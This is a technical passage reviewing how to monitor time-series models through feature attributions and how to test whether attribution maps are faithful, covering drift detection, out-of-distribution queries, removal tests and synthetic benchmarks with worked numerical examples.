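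The detector is an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random many times and treats a transaction as suspicious if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The explainer, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through the splits and credits the feature used at each one. If a split leaves the transaction in a group of 10 out of 100, that feature gets 10 points. ExIFFI therefore needs access to the forest and would not work on a black box.

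Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four periods. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution. Two tests detected no change in the relation between the features and fraud, so the shift looks like covariate shift, though both tests could have missed small changes.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five highest-scoring features with their training medians and recorded the relative change in the detector's output. For the original forest, this change fell 9%, from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the last. The paper presents this as a decline in fidelity, but the detector may instead have come to depend on more features, in which case replacing five of them would change the output less even if the explanation were exactly right. Consistent with this, the top five features'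 share of the total importance fell slightly, from 18% to 17%.

The more useful experiment tested the original forest's explanations on forests retrained with newer data. Replacing the five features that the old explanation ranked highest changed the new forest's output 72% to 77% as much as replacing the five that the new forest's own explanation ranked highest. Replacing five random features changed it only about 5% as much. The old explanations were thus roughly a quarter less effective than the new ones, but still useful.

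That loss hardly changed from the first period to the last. If drift were the main cause, the loss would probably grow as the data moved further from the original training period. A steady loss fits better with an effect of switching to another forest at all. Isolation Forests choose their splits at random, so even two forests trained on identical data would give somewhat different explanations. The study does not compare two such forests, so we can't tell how much of the one-quarter loss comes from new data.

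### How much maps change when nothing has shifted

The same problem arises whenever someone compares a map from before a shift with one from after. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) used a network that estimates a patient's risk of circulatory failure in the next 12 hours from 231 measurements and treatments. It updates the estimate every five minutes during the patient's week in intensive care. They applied 14 explanation methods to two patients and compared maps from consecutive time steps, only five minutes apart, at which the patient was already in circulatory failure.

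The maps from gradient, SHAP, occlusion and ablation methods differed greatly between the two steps, even though no hospital had changed its equipment and nobody had retrained the network. If one map had come from last year and the other from today, someone could easily have blamed the difference on drift.

This is weak evidence about how often such jumps occur, since Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and chose only two patients. Part of the difference may also come from how they aligned the maps. They found that gradient and SHAP methods gave most of the importance to the current reading. If a model uses only the latest reading, its map at step 199 highlights reading 199, and its map at step 200 highlights reading 200. The two maps share no highlighted point, although the model does the same thing both times. They would be identical if readings were numbered backward from the time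 of each prediction.

Some of the change may also be genuine, because a new laboratory result or a dose of a drug can alter the risk within five minutes. The researchers expected smooth maps because patients usually change slowly, and they recommend learned masks such as Dynamask, whose maps varied less. But Dynamask's objective penalises differences between neighbouring time steps, so it would produce smooth maps even of a model that reacts abruptly. Stable maps are easier to monitor, but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

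They also found that maps from occlusion, ablation and permutation gave some importance to readings taken after the prediction. This result is less open to interpretation because the network is designed so that it cannot use later readings. Altering those readings cannot change the prediction, so they should score zero, and any other value points to a fault in the explainer or the software around it.

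Detecting drift from attributions therefore requires knowing how much they vary without drift. Comparing maps of similar series from the same period gives one baseline. If the model has been retrained, training a second copy on the old data gives another. Arends and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.52 between retrained ECG networks, so a correlation of 0.5 between last year's maps and this year's would be no reason to suspect that the patients had changed.

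### Monitoring a model through its attributions

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned this kind of comparison into a monitoring method. It needs no correct answers for the new data, which often arrive late or never. It works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for held-out data from the training period and label them "old".
2. Compute attributions for the incoming data with the same model and label them "new".
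3. Train a simple classifier on half of these attributions to tell old from new.
4. Test it on the other half.

The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a random new attribution as more likely to be new than a random old one. A value near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell new attributions from old ones. A higher value means the model now combines its inputs differently, and the classifier's coefficients show which features' scores have changed.

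Monitoring the inputs instead raises alarms about changes that do not matter. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted a variable unrelated to the target. A test on the inputs detected the shift, but the predictions and attributions stayed the same.

Monitoring the predictions has the opposite weakness, because it can miss changes in the inputs that cancel out. Suppose a model adds x1 and x2, where x1 lies between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the attributions change even though the predictions have the same distribution as before. Measured from the old averages, x1's mean score rises from 0 to 1 and x2's falls from 0 to −1. With Shapley values, the distribution of predictions cannot change while the attributions stay the same, because the total of the attributions changes whenever the prediction does.

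A third simulation changed only the correlation between two inputs, from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input separately detected no shift, while the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. These p-values exaggerate the contrast, because with 50,000 samples even a small change can be highly significant. A classifier that saw both inputs together also detected the shift, so the attributions had an advantage only over tests that check one input at a time.

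In a test on real data, a model was trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. It was then applied to 2018 data from US states and Puerto Rico. The attributions for California in 2018 were the hardest to distinguish from those for the 2014 data, and the attributions for Puerto Rico were the easiest. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico. This ordering is plausible, but it does not show that the model's accuracy fell in the same order.

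Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot detect concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy, and they tested it only on tabular data. Their classifier, logistic regression, detects shifts in one direction, so it can also miss a change in spread. If a seasonal swing doubles, a reading's scores may range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, but their average stays at zero and the AUC stays near 0.5. Adding the absolute value of each score as an input would reveal the change.

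A random split between training and test data can also mislead with time series, because two 96-hour windows that start an hour apart share 95 of their hourly readings. The split puts near copies in both sets, so the classifier can do well by memorising a particular week. It is safer to train it on some weeks and test it on others. It also helps to compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained to tell apart two stretches of the old data, because an ordinary cold spell can otherwise look like lasting drift.

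### What an alarm means

The small forecasters show that an alarm by itself provides little information. The table uses occlusion, replacing inputs with the old training mean of 10. Before the change, every model receives (10, 10), correctly forecasts 10 and has a score of 0 for both inputs.

| Model and change | New forecast | New scores for x1 and x2 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, series falls to (6, 6) | 6, correct | 0 and −4 | Yes |
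| Level model, series falls to (6, 6) | 12, should be 6 | 6 and −4 | Yes |
| Jump model, new sensor reads (32, 32) | 32, correct | −42 and 22 | Yes |
| Plain model, the next value is now 8 | 10, should be 8 | 0 and 0 | No |

The plain model's scores change because the series has changed, and both the forecast and the attribution are right. For the level model, the attribution is also right, and the engineer can see from x1's new score of 6 exactly where the forecast went wrong. For the jump model, the explainer causes most of the alarm. It replaces x1 with the old mean, which produces the pair (10, 32), a rise of 22 that never occurred, and the model forecasts 74 for that pair. The last row shows concept drift. The inputs and attributions are unchanged, so the monitor raises no alarm while the forecasts go wrong.

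A change in attributions is thus a sign that the model or the explainer is behaving differently on the new data, but neither change nor stability is evidence about whether the attributions are faithful. In the fraud data, the ranking of features stayed much the same from one period to the next, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 for the original forest, while the measured fidelity drifted down. Ozechi therefore recommends tracking fidelity separately by repeating the removal test in each period, and recomputing explanations after every model update. The removal test needs a random control in every period. For time series, it also needs a better fill than the old median, which would cause the same problem as the old mean does for the jump model.

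Operators of forecasting models can measure errors sooner than operators of most classifiers. They can compare a load forecast for tomorrow with the actual load the day after, so they will notice the concept drift in the last row within days. Attributions can then help find the cause. If a model predicts whether a patient will develop heart disease in ten years, the correct answers come far too late, so the operator has to rely on indirect signs such as these.

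## Testing whether an attribution can be trusted

Nobody can observe the correct attribution for a black-box model directly, so every check on a heat map is indirect. A user can measure how far the explainer's queries are from real series, or remove the map's highest-ranked points and see how the model's output changes. A researcher with the training data can also train new models on masked series, or test the explainer on artificial series in which the relevant points are known. Any of these checks can lead someone to accept a false map or reject a true one.

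### How far the queries lie from real series

Kernel density estimation (KDE) puts a small bell curve around every training series and averages the curves. With N training series xᵢ of n values each, the estimated density at a series x is

p̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−n/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²),

where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two series and h sets the width of the curves. The KDE likelihood is the average of ln p̂(x) over all the altered series.

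KL divergence compares the density p of the altered series with the density q of the real ones:

KL = ∫ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)] dx.

It is zero when the densities are equal, and it grows when altered series often fall where real ones are rare.

MMD does not need densities. It uses a similarity k(a, b), commonly exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical series and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

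MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are random altered series, b and b′ are random real ones, and E is the average. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero.

Zheng and colleagues used these measures to compare the series that TimeX++ generates with three simpler fills on four artificial datasets. Each table cell lists the KDE likelihood (higher is better), then KL divergence and MMD (lower is better for both).

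| Fill | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −36.7 / 0.144 / 0.077 | −90.1 / 0.399 / 0.167 | −257.0 / 0.739 / 0.248 | −432.0 / 0.597 / 0.105 |
| Mean | −36.5 / 0.147 / 0.078 | −83.0 / 0.325 / 0.111 | −230.3 / 0.455 / 0.074 | −429.3 / 0.571 / 0.095 |
| Random values from the data | −53.9 / 0.289 / 0.024 | −100.1 / 0.498 / 0.009 | −260.2 / 0.721 / 0.026 | −474.5 / 0.976 / 0.104 |
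| TimeX++ | −28.8 / 0.096 / 0.016 | −57.9 / 0.060 / 0.078 | −191.3 / 0.038 / 0.014 | −426.4 / 0.538 / 0.073 |

TimeX++ has the best value in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although its lead on LowVar is small. The exception is MMD on SeqComb-UV, where random values from the data do best by a wide margin, but they have the worst KDE likelihood and KL divergence on that dataset.

The width of the similarity function, σ, may explain this disagreement. When σ is large compared with the distances between series, MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the average altered series and the average real series, divided by σ². Replacing values with random ones from the data hardly changes the average, so MMD is small even if every altered series is jagged. In the two-value forecaster, drawing x1 at random from the training data leaves the average of each value unchanged but puts many pairs outside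 the diagonal band.

KDE has a different bias, towards flat series. For any dataset, the average squared distance between a real series and the mean series, which equals the mean at every time step, is exactly half the average squared distance between two real series. KDE can therefore give a flat line, which no sensor records, a higher likelihood than a genuine recording. This fits the table, where zero and mean fills have a higher KDE likelihood than random values on all four datasets. The bias may also account for part of TimeX++'s lead, since its generator smooths the series.

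Zheng and colleagues did not include held-out real series in the comparison, so readers cannot tell whether −28.8 is typical of real series, too low, or suspiciously high. They state that a small MMD means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, but supporting that claim also requires knowing how much MMD varies between two groups of real series.

### What a distance cannot settle

All three measures describe a collection of queries, so they can miss a single bad query that changes a map. Suppose the training pairs are spread evenly over the diagonal band, h is 1, and an explainer makes 99 queries at (10, 10) and one at (0, 10). The last query's log density is about 36 lower than that of the others, but this lowers the average by only about 0.4. The jump model's forecast for that query is 28 instead of 10.

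Scoring each query separately helps, but KDE can still miss the queries that matter. With the same settings, the density at (10, 12), which activates the jump model's extra term, is within about 2% of the density at (8, 8), a real series at the corner of the band. Narrower curves would separate the two but need more data. If h is halved, keeping the same number of training series within reach of each query takes about 2ⁿ times as many series, where n is the number of values in each series. That is four times as many for two values. For FreqShapes, which has 6,100 series of 50 values, it is about a thousand trillion times as many.

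A large distance does not prove that the model misbehaves either. The pair (10, 0) is as far from the band as (0, 10), but all three example models give the same forecast for (10, 0).

For long series, checking a few properties that real series obey is often more useful. An engineer can compare the largest step between neighbouring values in each query with the largest step in held-out recordings, or check that the leads of an ECG still satisfy I − II + III = 0. For the two-value forecaster, checking the difference x2 − x1 would flag (10, 12). These checks catch only violations of the properties the engineer chose to test.

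### Giving unfamiliar queries less weight

An explainer can reduce the influence of an unfamiliar query rather than only report that it is unfamiliar. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) computes an inlier score for each altered input, which measures how well it fits the original data, and combines that score with the model's output. This scoring module works with occlusion, LIME and RISE, an image method that hides random patterns of pixels. The paper reports better results in most cases, with the most emphasis on RISE.

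*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) argues that methods that fill gaps in an image with realistic content can produce replacements that look plausible but still lie outside the true distribution, so it uses anomaly detection instead. But the anomaly detector is also a model of the data, so it has the weaknesses of any density estimate and can go out of date when the distribution shifts in deployment.

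Weighting queries by their inlier scores helps most when an explainer makes both familiar and unfamiliar queries. Suppose it explains the jump model at (10, 10) by replacing x1 first with 0 and then with 9.5. The first replacement gives x1 a score of −18 and the second a score of 0, so the plain average is −9. If the replacements have inlier scores of 0.1 and 1, respectively, the weighted average is about −1.6, which is much closer to the truth.

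Down-weighting or dropping unfamiliar queries cannot help when all the queries are about equally unfamiliar. If occlusion only fills with zeros, it produces the queries (0, 10) and (10, 0), which are equally far from the band of training data. Multiplying both effects by 0.1 changes the scores from −18 and 10 to −1.8 and 1, so x1 still looks more important than x2. Dropping both queries would leave no scores to explain the forecast.

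### Removing the top-ranked points

The most common test of an attribution replaces the highest-scoring points and records how the model's output changes. The reasoning is that if the attribution is right, the model's confidence should fall quickly.

When a test alters a series, the model's output can change because the model lost information or because the altered series is unfamiliar. Perturbation explainers have the same problem, so the test can give them high scores for their own errors. An explainer that marks the points where zeros disrupt the network's output will do well on a test that inserts zeros. The Cumulative Prediction Difference is circular in the same way.

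An attribution method should at least outperform a random ranking, but whether it does can depend on what replaces the removed values. On the simulated boilers, Zheng and colleagues removed 10% of the values at random, which left the classifier's performance at 0.814 with mean fill and 0.895 with zero fill. Removing the 10% that Dynamask ranked highest left it at 0.808 with mean fill and 0.555 with zero fill. Dynamask was therefore no better than chance with mean fill, but much better with zero fill.

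The random control should also use the same pattern of gaps as the attribution map, moved to random positions in the series. A map often marks whole stretches, and removing one long stretch may disturb the network more than removing many scattered points, so a control that removes scattered points is a less fair comparison.

Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argue that the usual test misleads for time series because it alters only the highest-ranked points. Suppose zeroing any ten values lowers a classifier's confidence from 97% to 60%. The ten points ranked highest by any attribution map would then appear important. Their metric, the Perturbation Effect Size, also accounts for the effect of altering the lowest-ranked points.

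Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a related metric, the degradation score:

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ [Lᵢ − Hᵢ], for i = 1 to m.

Hᵢ is the probability of the class after i removal steps starting from the highest-ranked point, and Lᵢ is the same probability when removal starts from the lowest-ranked point. The score lies between −1 and 1. In the example of the ten zeros, both orders lower the confidence equally, so the score is correctly 0.

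Comparing the two removal orders corrects only for the damage they share. For the jump model at (10, 10), setting x1 to zero changes the forecast by 18, and setting x2 to zero changes it by 10. The comparison would still score the false ranking higher, because the model extrapolates only when x1 is removed.

### When the test works for only one class

Baer and colleagues found that a good average score can come almost entirely from one class. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on four public datasets (FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices) and tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, two variants that average gradients over many points, and occlusion. For each class, they drew 300 test series and replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2%.

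To expose differences between classes, they subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes the adjusted score is

DS − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|,

where DS₁ and DS₀ are the average scores for each class. If the classes have equal numbers of series, this equals the lower of the two class scores. For more classes, the penalty averages over all pairs. The table shows occlusion maps of InceptionTime, tested with zero fill.

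| Dataset | Average score | Class-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices (seven classes) | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On FordA, these figures imply a score of about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain fill values with certain classes. If a network classifies a series of zeros as "normal", inserting zeros into a faulty series moves the prediction towards "normal", but inserting them into a normal series leaves the prediction unchanged, however good the attribution map is. Baer and colleagues suggest this could also help explain why Schlegel and Keim changed at most about 60% of the predictions on most datasets, whichever fill they used.

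The choice of replacement values can reverse the test's result. For occlusion maps of ResNet on the Wafer dataset, the average degradation score was 0.329 when removed values were replaced with the average of the preceding stretch, but −0.164 when they were replaced with random noise. A negative score means that removing the lowest-ranked points did more damage than removing the highest-ranked ones. In most datasets, replacing values with negative constants tended to give negative adjusted scores, while replacing them with 0.5 often did well.

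Averaging the score over a whole test set adds another distortion, because the average can change with the class mix even if the network and its maps stay the same. If the score is 0.4 for one class and 0 for the other, the average is 0.36 when the first class makes up 90% of the data and 0.04 when it makes up 10%.

The adjusted score reveals the imbalance but does not correct it. It falls in the same way whether the maps are worse for one class or the network treats the fill as evidence for that class. It is more informative to report each class separately, using fills that push the prediction in different directions.

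### Removing the points before training

Training a model on masked series brings masked queries into its training distribution. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test for image classifiers. It removes the points an explainer ranks highest in every training and test input, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the removed points carried information the rest of the input could not replace.

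Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the new model may use different features from the old one. It can recover much of the lost information from correlated inputs, as in the bicycle-rental example, so a correct map may appear wrong. ROAR therefore measures redundancy in the data as much as the quality of the map. Turbé and colleagues say ROAR's inventors acknowledged this limitation.

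If an explainer marks the P wave whenever *f* predicts one disease and the T wave whenever it predicts another, a new model trained with the marked waves removed can learn to diagnose the disease from which wave is missing. Its accuracy then stays high even though the attribution map correctly identified the waves *f* relied on.

These objections matter when someone must explain a particular model, for instance after a wrong diagnosis. They matter less to a hospital deciding which leads to record in future, because it would train a new model on those leads, and the relevant figure is that model's accuracy.

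Turbé and colleagues avoid training a separate model for every map by masking random parts of the series during the original training. For each batch, they randomly choose the share of time steps to replace (0 to 80%) and the length of each replaced block (1 to 7 steps). They replace these steps with noise that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and use the same noise in the later removal test.

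Their test measures the relative fall in the predicted probability. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the relative fall is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.67. They plot this against the share of points removed and take the area under the curve, so a map scores well if removing a few top-ranked points has a large effect. They tested six explainers and a random ranking on three datasets and three networks. On their artificial dataset, the areas were:

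| Ranking | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Turbé and colleagues write that removing the most relevant points always had a larger effect than removing random ones. But in their results, KernelSHAP scored below the random ranking in four of the nine combinations of dataset and network. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same kind of score, so the gap between their results probably comes from how accurately each method estimated it with a limited number of queries, not from what the scores mean.

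They also checked whether the size of a score is meaningful. If it is, removing points that carry 10% of the total positive score should weaken the prediction by the same share. None of the six methods showed this proportional relationship. A point with a score of 0.10 was usually more important than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction, so the colours on an attribution map are better read as a ranking than as percentages.

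Masked training makes the test fairer, but the claim that it keeps the distribution identical is too strong. Removing the top-ranked points from an ECG may blank out every QRS complex and nothing else, a pattern that random blocks of up to seven steps would almost never produce. Turbé and colleagues chose the block lengths to match the stretches their explainers marked, which reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

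Like Hase, Xie and Bansal's extra training, masked training produces a different network, which may rely on more of the series. The test applies directly if a company deploys that network, but if the company already uses a normally trained one, good results on the network trained with masking are only indirect evidence about the explainer.

### Series with a planted answer

Artificial data allow a more direct comparison. The designer generates background noise, adds a pattern that determines the class, and records where the pattern is. After training a classifier, the designer measures how well an explainer recovers the recorded points, usually with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

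The score needs a correction when the patterns differ in length, because a random map does better when more points count as correct. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use

(AUPRC − share of points marked) / (1 − share of points marked).

When AUPRC is rescaled so that a random map scores about 0, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.50 if a fifth of the points are truly relevant and 0.33 if two-fifths are.

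One study built eight datasets of 150-step series, using level shifts, pulses, sine waves and trends as patterns. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it lasted 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0. The study applied gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to ResNet and InceptionTime, then compared the known positions of the patterns with the results of a removal test.

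The two tests usually favoured opposite classes. Attributions recovered the planted pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but their degradation scores in the removal test were better for class 0 in six. Within each class and dataset, the average rank correlation between the tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so an attribution that located the pattern well was hardly more likely to do well in the removal test.

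One possible reason, which Baer and colleagues did not test, is that every training series contains a pattern, so a series without one belongs to neither class. They replaced some removed points with noise from the same distribution as the background. This makes each new value realistic, but the whole series is still unlike anything in training. If a network happens to assign patternless series to class 1, removing the pattern will change its predictions for class 0 much more than for class 1.

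We can know the planted pattern exactly and still not know what the network uses. In the datasets where the patterns differ only in length, a network could recognise the longer one from its two ends and ignore the middle. A faithful map would then mark the ends and miss most of the "correct" points. Baer and colleagues saw low scores for level shifts and think the explainers may have marked the points where the level changed instead of the whole stretch.

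Turbé and colleagues also object to earlier benchmarks that shift the average of part of a series, because a network may need only some of the shifted part and may use information outside it. In their artificial dataset, each series has six channels of 500 steps. Two channels contain a sine wave that lasts 100 steps, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two frequencies exceeds a threshold. The network therefore has to use both channels, and it cannot succeed by measuring an average. But it could still estimate each frequency from 30 of the 100 steps without using the rest.

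The designer of a synthetic dataset can check whether a network uses the pattern, because the program that generated the data can also generate realistic changes to it. Redrawing the background while keeping the pattern should leave the output unchanged if the network uses only the pattern. Switching to another valid frequency should change the output when the class changes. These altered inputs all come from the training distribution, which is not possible in tests on hospital records. The checks show whether the network uses the pattern as a whole, but not which points in the pattern it uses.

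Artificial data are most useful for rejecting explainers. If a network has been shown to use a pattern and an explainer puts its highest scores elsewhere, the explainer has failed on an easy case. Success is weaker evidence that an explainer can be trusted, because real recordings have correlated channels, slow trends and overlapping patterns that the artificial series lack.

### An order of tests for one prediction

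Someone deciding whether to trust an attribution map for a single prediction can first test whether the input differs from the training data. If it does, the prediction needs to be checked before the map.

1. Compare the input with held-out real series. For example, measure its distance to the nearest training series and see where that distance ranks among those of 1,000 held-out series. Check simple properties too, such as the largest step between neighbouring values.
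2. Apply the same comparison to each altered series that the explainer creates. For integrated gradients, use the points along the path.
3. Recompute the map with another fill or baseline, including at least one realistic fill.
4. Train several copies of the model on the same data with different random seeds and compare their maps of the same input.
5. Remove the top-ranked points and compare the effect with that of 99 random rankings whose gaps have the same shape. Use more than one fill. If the map beats all 99, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1%.

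The fourth step requires the training data and may take too much computation for a large model. A user who skips it can still draw conclusions about *f* but should avoid claims about the data.

| Test | What a good result permits | What a bad result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The training data include similar series, but the prediction may still be wrong, for example after concept drift | The model may be extrapolating; an accurate map does not make the prediction safer |
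| Familiar queries | The scores probably describe *f* on realistic series, though the fill may restore hidden evidence | The scores may come from extrapolation, but they are not necessarily false |
| Other fills and baselines | The result does not depend on the choices tried, though these may share an error | Either the fills make different comparisons or *f* reacts to unfamiliar series; nobody should report the map without its fill |
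| Retrained copies | This training procedure reliably leads to similar maps | The map may be right about *f*, but it is weak evidence about the data |
| Random rankings | Under this fill, *f* responds more to the marked points than to others | The ranking may be uninformative, or other points may carry the same evidence |

The jump model's forecast for (10, 10) shows why the removal test comes last. Occlusion with zero fill scores x1 at −18 and x2 at 10. The input passes the first test because it lies in the middle of the training data. Both queries fail the second because they are about 8 units outside the band.

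Changing the fill from 0 to 9.5 changes x1's score to 0 and x2's to 0.5, so x1's apparent influence disappears. The smaller difference between the input and the fill explains why x2's score shrinks, but not why x1's falls to 0, because a model that really used x1 in this range would respond to a change of 0.5.

The training data do not determine the coefficient in the extra term, so a retrained copy might have 0.5 instead of 2. Its scores with zero fill would then be −4.5 and 10, which reverses the ranking of the two values.

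The false map still passes the removal test with zero fill. Removing x1, its top-ranked value, moves the forecast by 18, while removing a value chosen at random moves it by 14 on average. Someone who ran only that test would keep the map and conclude that the model relies mainly on x1. With a fill of 9.5, removing x1 has no effect and removing x2 moves the forecast by 0.5, so the map does worse than a random choice.
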